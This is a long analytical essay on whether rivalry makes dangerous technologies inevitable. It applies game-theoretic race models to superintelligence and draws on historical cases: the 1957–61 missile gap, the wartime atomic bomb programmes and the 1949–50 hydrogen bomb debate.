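The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. In a rivalry of this kind, each country prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, perhaps because the weapon also endangers its owner.

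| Stag hunt | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by matching B's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable. Which one A chooses depends on what it expects B to do. Suppose A thinks B will refrain with probability p, and the scores measure how much A values each result. Then refraining is worth 4p + (1 − p) to A and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A refrains if p is above one half.

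*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (*AI Frontiers*, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be a stag hunt. The winner would risk provoking a military strike, losing control of its own system, and concentrating so much power that its democracy collapsed. It concludes that the worse these dangers are, the more willing states will be to accept imperfect verification. The arithmetic partly supports this. If mutual building scores 1.5 instead of 2, A refrains whenever p is above one third.

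But a decisive technology also makes it worse to be the only side without it. If the score for that outcome falls from 1 to −1 and the others stay as they are in the table, A needs to be more than 75% sure that B will hold back before it makes sense for A to do the same. Believing that superintelligence would be immensely powerful can therefore make restraint easier or harder, depending on whether a government is more afraid of the technology or of its rival.

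Countries can also escape a prisoner's dilemma if they can watch each other and respond. Suppose the scores in the first table are yearly, and A and B agree to refrain for ten years. Keeping the agreement gives A 30 in total. If A cheats for D years before B notices and starts building too, A gets 4D + 2(10 − D), which is more than 30 only if the cheating stays hidden for over five years. This reasoning fails if A can gain a permanent advantage before B notices, which is what governments fear most about a decisive weapon.

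### Dafoe's account of competition

Allan Dafoe studied technological determinism as an academic before joining Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he tried to explain why technology has followed regular trends even though every invention involves people making choices. Researchers who study particular inventions closely tend to find arguments, accidents and alternatives, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks each group can be right at its own scale, and that competition links the individual choices to the long-term patterns.

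In his account, any group can ignore a new technology, but if another group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the first must eventually adopt it too or lose resources and territory to the second. Technology opens a door, he says, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Wars are rare, so groups usually act in anticipation, as when a government copies a rival's weapon long before anyone has used it.

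Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. They brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns. Some gunsmiths kept making matchlocks, so Dafoe goes too far in saying the technology was forgotten. But Japan did fall far behind Western weaponry. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

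Japan's choice was real, and it lasted for more than two centuries, until other countries became able and willing to override it. The sea helped, because a country with powerful neighbours on its land borders would probably have had much less time. Dafoe acknowledges that few cases are so clear. Milner and Solstad argue more broadly, in *Technological Change and the International System*, that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up technology adoption, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. Their argument mostly concerns technology that already exists elsewhere.

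Dafoe's argument is also strongest when applied to adoption. A country that declines a decisive advantage falls behind only if somebody else takes it, so Dafoe's mechanism explains why it is hard to abstain alone but does not show that states could never abstain together. The mechanism also assumes that the technology gives its owner an advantage. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that people who want to race for advanced AI often take this for granted. A country could win the race and still end up in a Cold War-style standoff, with both sides more dangerous than before.

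### A race that nobody can leave

Competition can also make a technology more dangerous by giving developers a reason to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

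Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. By cutting its safety by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

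The chance of a disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The table shows the results when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In these cases, adding teams makes a disaster more likely, because each team has less chance of winning and therefore less to lose by taking risks. But extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner is then more likely to be a highly capable team that felt no need to take risks.

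More surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know how far ahead or behind they are. A leading team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but one that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay in front. In every row of the table, the added danger from close races outweighs the benefit of large leads.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team can stay out of the race, and one of them always builds the AI. The model can therefore show how rivalry affects safety, but not whether rivalry makes the technology inevitable. It also limits how bad a disaster can be. When e, the enmity between teams, is 1, a disaster is no worse for a team than losing, so a team that otherwise expects to lose has no reason to avoid taking risks with everyone's safety. A government that expected a disaster to kill its own citizens might consider it worse than losing.

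### A race with the option to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses avoids that risk but gives up speed. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If either side loses control, both suffer a cost C, which can be greater than 1, so a disaster can be much worse than losing the race.

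Let s be the safety level of a state that races (0.85), and let P be a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The remaining variable, σ, is uncertainty. When σ is small, even a slight lead in capability or speed nearly guarantees victory. If its rival pauses, a state also prefers to pause when

C > [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)] × (1 − P) − 1.

A similar formula gives the cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these results:

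| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Each state pauses even if the other races if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause. A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier because losing the race does a state less harm. More uncertainty also makes a pause easier because a state gains less from racing while its rival pauses.

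A clear lead creates a different problem, which trust would not solve. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and one state has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the weaker state races even when it knows that the leader has paused, because racing is its best chance of overtaking. If C is above 3.6, both states pause.

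These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed risk. If racing carried a 5% chance of losing control instead of 15%, two equally capable states in the top row would need C to be above about 2.9 for a mutual pause to be stable. Nobody knows the true risk, and governments act on what they believe it to be. Roussel and colleagues argue from open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes that people are taking the danger more seriously. These are signs of concern, but they do not show that any government thinks C is high enough. Some of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

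Another limitation of the model is that when both states "pause", one of them still wins eventually, though safely. The model therefore supports the idea that rivals could accept a delay to make a technology safer, but it doesn't show whether they could agree never to build it. Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, yet their formulas always produce a winner.

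They also leave out domestic politics and include only two states. Each state chooses once, so neither can watch the other and respond. A leader that could resume work as soon as its rival started racing might deter the rival from trying. More states would probably make a pause harder, while domestic politics could push a government either way.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

Each of these models assumes a rival exists, but governments have sometimes raced against rivals that were making little progress. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead large enough to threaten the American bomber force with a surprise attack. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in the 1960 presidential election.

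The early forecasts in the table come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Those made in September 1961 come from the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), which counts launchers.

| Date of estimate | Who made it | Estimated Soviet ICBMs | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 500 in 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
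| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 in 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | 36 at the end of 1960 | 2 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | 100 in mid-1961 | about 4 |
| September 1961 | Air Force intelligence | about 50 in mid-1961 | about 4 |
| September 1961 | Other US intelligence agencies | 10–25 at the time | about 4 |

The US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63, October 18* (1963) concluded that the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM on only four launchers, all at a single site. This count excludes launch pads at the Soviet test range. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

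The Soviet Union could have built more ICBMs than it did. Its first model worked well but was extremely bulky, and American analysts later concluded that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and concentrate on a smaller successor. Early American estimates mostly described how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that he was presenting, for the first time, an estimate of how many it probably would deploy.

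In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study published by the CIA, Bird and Bird blame the mistake on Soviet secrecy, poor information, biased analysis and deception. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son the important thing was that Americans believed in Soviet power. The bluff may have deterred an attack, but it also gave the United States a reason to build more missiles. High estimates suited the Air Force, which wanted missiles, and the Democrats, who wanted to win the election. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the official estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it.

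Spy planes and satellites eventually settled the question, and the better information improved forecasts. In September 1961, the agencies other than the Air Force expected 75–125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. By October 1963, those agencies counted 105–120.

The scare is weaker evidence that an imagined race created the ICBM. America's first ICBM became operational in September 1959, less than two years after the alarm began, so much of the work must have started earlier. The fear of a gap probably had more effect on how quickly the United States deployed missiles and how many it bought. Even after learning that the gap was imaginary, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a later type of ICBM. By then the programme had money and supporters, and the Soviet Union really was building a larger force.

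### Are imagined races common?

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that experts should be slow to believe they are in a race. They use two examples, the missile gap and the wartime fear of a German atomic bomb. In both cases, they say, talented people rushed to build a dangerous weapon ahead of a rival that was not rushing, and made the danger arrive sooner. They quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, as saying that the 1961 estimate found "exactly four ICBMs". The September estimate actually gave 10–25, but their main point still holds, because the United States had about 40.

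They want governments to gather as much intelligence about rivals as possible and to assess it without giving extra weight to the most alarming voices. They also warn that software may be harder to verify than missiles, and that a country could easily fake progress in AI and provoke others into trying to match it.

Hindsight makes such mistakes look easier to avoid than they were, as Ruhl argued in a comment on an earlier essay by Belfield. After Sputnik, the Soviet Union seemed likely to dominate in rockets. Ruhl argues that a government that is very uncertain about a rival should weigh the possible outcomes, including the worst, instead of simply being sceptical. He thinks the decision to build the atomic bomb was right given what its supporters knew. He also notes that some assessments of rivals have been accurate or have underestimated them, as with thermonuclear weapons.

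A government might race to build a weapon on weak evidence that a rival is doing the same, because letting the rival get it first could be much worse than racing unnecessarily. Suppose an unnecessary race does 1 unit of harm and letting a hostile state get the weapon first does 9. Ignoring the harm from a race that turns out to be necessary, racing has the lower expected harm whenever the chance that the rival is racing is above 10%. A government could reasonably follow this rule even if its rival turned out not to be racing most of the time. A few famous mistakes therefore don't prove that the decisions were unreasonable. They also don't show how often governments overestimate their rivals, because nobody has counted the correct assessments and underestimates in the same way.

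By the same numbers, if the chance that the rival is racing is 20%, the expected loss from racing unnecessarily is 0.8, so reliable information about whether the rival is racing would be worth up to that much. The calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but a decision to race can change it. Mateusz warns that an American project to win a decisive advantage through AI could trigger the Chinese effort it was meant to beat.

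### What rivals can find out

Better information about a rival can make a race more dangerous or remove the main reason for it, depending on what the information shows. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the teams are already racing, and a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. The missile gap was an imaginary race, which better information exposed by showing that the rival was not racing.

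Rivals can monitor some technologies more easily than others. Soviet ICBM sites needed railway spurs, large buildings and fixed launch pads, so rivals could eventually find them with cameras. A small laboratory or a piece of software leaves far fewer signs. An agreement can work without perfect inspection, but only if each side expects to discover cheating in time to respond before the other gains a lasting advantage.

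Even when it faces a rival, a state may build a weapon because it wants to dominate, or because its armed forces and manufacturers want the work. A government can reject those reasons without leaving itself defenceless. Rivalry makes a technology unavoidable only while each side believes the other will go ahead and neither can reliably check.

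## The atomic bomb, 1938 to 1949

Germany, Britain, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union all investigated atomic weapons during the Second World War, but only the United States built one before the war ended. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, compares this to a natural experiment. Physicists in all five countries could read about nuclear fission in journals in 1939, so this knowledge alone cannot explain why only the United States succeeded by 1945.

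### The discovery of fission

Nobody who helped discover fission was trying to make a weapon. In 1934 the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi began bombarding elements with neutrons, particles without an electric charge, to see how the nuclei would change. He split some uranium nuclei without realizing it and thought he might have made new, heavier elements. Most experts doubted that atomic energy would have any practical use soon. In *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history, Gosling (2010) writes that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed such hopes in 1933 as "moonshine".

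In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Within weeks Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy. Niels Bohr brought the news to New York on 16 January 1939. Ten days later he and Fermi announced it at a conference in Washington, and American laboratories began confirming the result.

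Somebody else would probably have discovered fission soon. After the war Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, wrote that Philip Abelson had been about to find it there, and that if the Germans had kept it secret the Americans would have had it "within a few weeks". In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) agrees that another discoverer was likely, since a team in Paris was doing similar experiments.

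Physicists could also have discovered fission much earlier. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nuclei in Fermi's experiments might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof and had little influence. If physicists had tested her idea then, governments might have entered the war with five years of research behind them instead of a few months.

A bomb also needs a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. Ord names only two people who thought of a neutron chain reaction before anyone knew of fission: Leo Szilard in 1933 and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau in 1934. After the news of fission, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each independently saw the possibility within about a week. This fits Mokyr's account of multiple discovery, in which an idea becomes hard to miss once the knowledge it depends on exists.

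### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, tried to keep the next results from the Germans. He had already proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous findings only with each other, but his British colleagues thought his chain reaction would not work and disliked secrecy in science.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that perhaps physicists should take steps to prevent publication, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on any (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*). His later account in *The Intellectual Migration* was less tentative. He recalled saying that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie on 4 February about his own work on fission and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French team reported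 in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

By then Szilard had a better plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing, so authors could keep their claim to be first. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to hold back the papers from Columbia University, where he and Szilard worked. Two leading British physicists promised support, other American laboratories joined, and Bohr went along despite his doubts. The French were the main group that had not agreed.

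Joliot-Curie and his colleagues refused for several reasons. They believed in open science and thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They also needed credit for their discoveries to raise money, and they doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have taken the proposal more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. On 22 April Joliot-Curie's group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which suggested that a chain reaction was possible. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office began its own project.

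The desire for priority was therefore only part of the problem. The physicists were also in something like a stag hunt, in which holding back made sense only if everyone else did, and they had a few weeks to build trust across an ocean. About a year later, with Europe at war, they managed to censor themselves. In 1940 they withheld, among other results, the finding that a reactor could produce plutonium, a new element that could be used in place of rare uranium. But secrecy also had a drawback. Ruzza notes in *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* that withholding papers aroused Soviet interest, and Ord and other writers describe extensive Soviet spying.

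### The British calculation

Physicists who knew about fission still had good reasons to think a bomb was impractical. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form useful for a weapon. It is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it is extremely difficult. A single 1940 mass spectrometer would have taken about 27,000 years to separate one gram.

The American government's early effort reflected these doubts. In October 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt received a letter, drafted by Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein, about the danger of a German bomb. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee, whose first grant was $6,000. In May 1941 a scientific review concluded that a bomb was unlikely before 1945, and a second review in July gave no assurance of immediate applications.

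In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium-235 than physicists had assumed. Their estimate was too low, but it made it look possible to build a bomb during the war. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) attributes the work to scientific curiosity, while Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project* stresses the two men's fear that the Nazis would get a bomb first. Both motives seem plausible, and Frisch and Peierls may not have separated them.

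Their memorandum led Britain to set up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists. In its report, the committee estimated that a bomb could be ready in about two years. A draft reached senior American officials in July 1941. Ord describes how Lyman Briggs, who ran the Uranium Committee, had filed away his copy without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and took the British results directly to Lawrence.

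Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, presented the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost. The United States entered the war two months later. In March 1942 Roosevelt wrote that time was "very much of the essence", and over the rest of the year he approved a programme to produce weapons.

Fear of Germany helped drive this decision, but the fear rested on little information about the German effort. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the reactor work in Chicago, warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had no access to intelligence on that effort. He was assuming that German scientists were as capable as his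 own. The assumption was reasonable, but it also supported his request for more resources.

Few people had a chance to object. Bush passed the information to Roosevelt, who apparently approved the programme without consulting any outside body. Wellerstein thinks a more bureaucratic process could easily have delayed or stopped the project.

### What it took to build

The United States then created an industry to build the bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and its workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944. Turnover was so high that roughly 500,000 people worked on it at some point, almost 1% of the country's civilian labour force. In 1944 the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day on the project, so every six days it spent as much as the government had spent on fission between 1939 and 1941.

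Most of the money went on making the nuclear material. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee took 63% of the total and the plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington State took 21%. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took only 4%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. The Charpie panel later gave a broadly similar rule of thumb for civilian products, that research is a small part of the cost.

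The other countries' programmes were tiny by comparison. The figures below, from Ord, Popp and colleagues, Gosling and Wellerstein, measure different things, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

| Country | Wartime effort |
|---|---|
| United States | $2 billion; about 125,000 workers at the peak |
| Germany | About 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate |
| Britain | A small research programme, whose scientists later joined the American project |
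| Japan | About 100 researchers |
| Soviet Union | About 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 |

Roosevelt did not know how much the bomb would cost when he committed to it. In November 1941 Compton's reviewers estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million. By the end of 1942 Bush was asking for $400 million for the whole project, a fifth of what it eventually cost. Frisch and Peierls had also underestimated how much uranium a bomb needed. The case for building it therefore rested partly on errors that made it look easier than it was. A more accurate forecast might have led the United States to wait.

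Even with this level of spending, the bomb was almost too late for the war. The project had produced three bombs by the summer of 1945, including one for a test in July. Wellerstein writes that if the project had taken a few months longer, the war could easily have ended, or American troops could easily have invaded Japan, before any bombs were ready.

### Whether Germany tried

Germany had a head start in 1939. Its scientists had discovered fission, it had some of the world's best physicists, and its government would certainly have wanted such a weapon. Yet in early 1942 the Army Ordnance Office, which ran the uranium project, decided against a major effort and handed the work back to a civilian research council. German scientists continued small reactor experiments but did not get a reactor to work before the war ended.

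Manfred Popp (not the economist who studied energy patents) and colleagues ask whether Germany could have built a bomb. They compare the cost of the Manhattan Project with that of the V-2 rocket, which Germany mass-produced. The V-2 programme cost about 2 billion marks, or $800 million at the 1940 exchange rate. Germany's economy was about 44% the size of America's, so the burden was equivalent to the United States spending roughly $1.8 billion. Germany could therefore afford one project on this scale, but probably not two. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, started the V-2 programme only after he became convinced in June 1942 that pursuing an atomic bomb was futile.

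A uranium bomb would have been out of Germany's reach. Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion, or 3 billion marks, one and a half times the cost of the V-2 programme. By the end of the war it was using close to 1% of America's electricity, which would have been about 3% of Germany's 1943 output. Plutonium was more realistic, since Hanford cost only about half as much as the V-2. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940, though they consider success very unlikely. The Allies took more than five years to get from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to a test. At that pace, a German project begun in mid-1940 would have finished after Germany's surrender.

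They mainly argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than that it tried and failed. They find no German equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, and without one officials had no sound basis for committing large resources. A German report of February 1942 praised the potential of plutonium, but its technical section, based on 140 secret papers, showed that nobody had followed this up. Germany also neglected cyclotrons, which it would have needed to make and study small samples of plutonium. During the war, German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by people whom a serious bomb project would almost certainly have needed.

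The historian Mark Walker, the leading authority on the German project, takes a different view. According to Popp and colleagues, he argues that whether the scientists tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. The Nazi state did not make the necessary industrial effort, but in his view the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials and resources they had. Wellerstein similarly attributes the 1942 decision to resources and risk, not ignorance.

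The best evidence against this comes from Farm Hall, the English country house where the British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists in 1945. Their conversations after they heard about Hiroshima showed that Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, had not worked out how much material a bomb would need. Walker attributes this to temporary confusion, but Wellerstein writes that the Germans predicted the amount more accurately than Frisch and Peierls did. The two claims are hard to reconcile. The Allied mission that searched for German nuclear work may also have missed some documents.

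Popp and colleagues seem right that Germany had no weapons programme in any ordinary sense, but their claims about how hard individual scientists tried are weaker. They suggest that some may have kept their distance from a brutal regime, but admit that nobody will ever know. The German decision was not clearly an example of restraint. Walker argues that officials thought a bomb would come too late to be useful, while Popp and colleagues argue that officials never received a proper proposal to accept or refuse.

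### After the German threat faded

Rivalry with Germany helped to start the Manhattan Project, but the project continued after Germany turned out to be far behind. British intelligence had a spy in German scientific publishing and could easily follow Heisenberg's movements. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, and they told the Americans.

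General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but wrote that the Allies could not disregard it until they had explained away reports of German uranium supplies and early scientific interest. He treated the absence of a visible programme as weak evidence that none existed, which was sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic. Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because the possibility of a German bomb could justify almost anything.

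Other officials gradually stopped describing the project as a race. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. In June he told some of them that the race had been "in the early part of this effort". In November the scientific head of the Allied search mission, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. The mission confirmed this in the spring of 1945.

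Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944. He later wrote that once the German threat had gone, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", though historians have suggested that other factors may have contributed. No other scientist left for the reason he gave, and Makhijani (2025) notes that nobody quit when Germany surrendered. Los Alamos employed about 2,500 people by the end of the war, so one resignation made little difference to the schedule. A mass resignation might have caused a significant delay, but Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, discouraged discussion of how the bomb should be used, and the work left little time for it.

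By then the project had other purposes. The war with Japan continued, and military planners had been considering Japanese targets for some time. In June 1943 Bush had told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would change if the United States intended to use the bomb against Japan instead of Germany. Some senior scientists and officials also hoped that a horrifying first use would persuade governments to accept international control of atomic energy. The United States had already paid for most of the factories, so stopping would have meant giving up the bomb to save only the remaining cost.

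Makhijani (2025) argues in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* that a decision in December 1944 to speed up work on the bomb closed off a future without nuclear weapons. There was certainly a chance then to stop the wartime bomb, but it is much less clear that nuclear weapons could have been prevented altogether, because the Soviet Union already had a programme and knew a good deal about the American one.

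### The first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union officially began nuclear research in 1939 but gave it a much lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941. In April 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Joseph Stalin to urge more work on a bomb, and Ruzza credits this letter with speeding up the programme. It was still very small in 1943 because the country was fighting for survival and could not spare the resources.

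Spies at the Manhattan Project gave Soviet scientists information that had taken the Americans years to produce. The most important spy was probably Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation. The spies told the Soviet Union which approaches worked, but it still had to obtain uranium and build reactors and factories. Belfield and Ruhl argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the American project brought the Soviet bomb forward, because without it there would have been no American secrets to steal. According to the head of the Soviet programme, uranium captured in Germany also brought forward the first Soviet plutonium-producing reactor by about a year.

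The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 turned this modest programme into an urgent one. Two weeks later Stalin put it under a special committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, and gave it enormous resources. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, closely based on the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the programme a year or two.

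Hiroshima proved to every government that a bomb was possible, much as the rumour about the Navier–Stokes equations suggested that those problems could be solved. Szilard argued in 1960 that if the United States had not bombed Japan, the Soviet Union would have lacked a major incentive to hurry. Ruzza replies that such arguments are easy to reverse, since the Soviet Union might have acted more aggressively if it had never seen the bomb used. Stalin's spies would also have told him about an unused American bomb. Not using the bomb might therefore have slowed the Soviet programme, but probably would not have ended it.

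### Changing one thing at a time

Wellerstein warns that nobody can remove one event from history and know what would have followed. Historians can still ask which decisions an event influenced, whether somebody else was about to do the same thing, and what happened in countries where the event did not occur. The judgments in the table are based on this kind of reasoning.

| What is removed | Effect on the date | Effect on whether a bomb ever arrives |
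|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter | Probably little | Almost none |
| The British calculation | Probably no bomb by August 1945 | Probably small |
| The world war | Probably a delay of years, perhaps decades | Uncertain, but arrival still seems likely |

Ruzza and Wellerstein both think the letter was unnecessary. Ruzza argues that Szilard would have found another way to reach Roosevelt. Szilard and Einstein had tried to recruit the aviator Charles Lindbergh as a messenger, before learning that he wanted to keep America out of the war. Wellerstein argues that the letter achieved less than people suppose. It led to the Uranium Committee, which by early 1941 had failed to persuade senior scientists that a bomb was worth building. Wellerstein's argument is stronger because it holds even if nobody would have written another letter.

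The British calculation mattered more because it changed the minds of the people who controlled the money. Before it arrived, the Americans were heading towards the conclusion the Germans reached in 1942, that a bomb was possible but not worth the effort during the war. Wellerstein, who calls the wartime bomb "an unexpected and improbable outcome", therefore thinks the United States would probably not have had one ready by the summer of 1945 without the British push.

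That judgment is about when the bomb was built. Only the United States had the money, the industry and the safety from attack to finish one by 1945, so one change of mind in Washington could have delayed it past that date. Given more time, a bomb could have been developed in other ways. Berkeley scientists identified plutonium in February 1941 without British help, and Lawrence was already pressing for faster work. Soviet physicists independently worked out the main point about fast neutrons that the early American programme had missed. Someone would probably have repeated the British calculation, though perhaps not until after the war.

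Without a world war, no government would have had the same reason to spend so much so quickly. Research between 1939 and 1941 went at roughly the normal pace of science. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that even during the war, American leaders would have rejected such an expensive project if they had thought it would not help defeat Germany.

But peacetime research would have made a bomb cheaper. Scientists on both sides wanted reactors to power ships and generate electricity, and a country with reactors can produce plutonium. After the war, small teams also developed a working version of a uranium separation method that the Manhattan Project had abandoned. Ord reports that fairly minor improvements to existing engineering made it about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives. This fits Bostrom's picture of the sandbox, in which progress elsewhere gradually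 makes a neglected technology easier.

Without the war, the chance of a bomb would have depended on how likely each country was to build one in a given year, which nobody can measure. Suppose that, once reactors were common, five powers each had an independent 3% chance per year of building a bomb. The chance that at least one would do so within 20 years is 95%. If each had only a 0.5% chance per year, perhaps because they trusted each other or had agreed on inspections, it falls to 39%. Historians can say with some confidence how close the United States came to waiting, because they have the letters and minutes from 1941. They have no such records for a peaceful 1950s, so their belief that the bomb would have arrived anyway rests mainly on how many countries had the knowledge to build one and might eventually have wanted to.

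## The hydrogen bomb and the decision of 1950

American leaders approved the atomic bomb with almost no debate about whether to build it, but they argued for four months about the hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to make. In a hydrogen bomb, an atomic bomb sets off fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Physicists had discussed the idea since 1941 and expected such a bomb to be up to 1,000 times as powerful as those dropped on Japan.

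The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, made the question urgent. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to respond with "a quantum jump", with an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project if necessary. The commission asked its scientific advisers what they thought.

### The advice against

The General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October 1949. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. They still wanted more atomic bombs, including some for battlefield use, and supported work on "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion to make an atomic bomb more efficient. They thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years.

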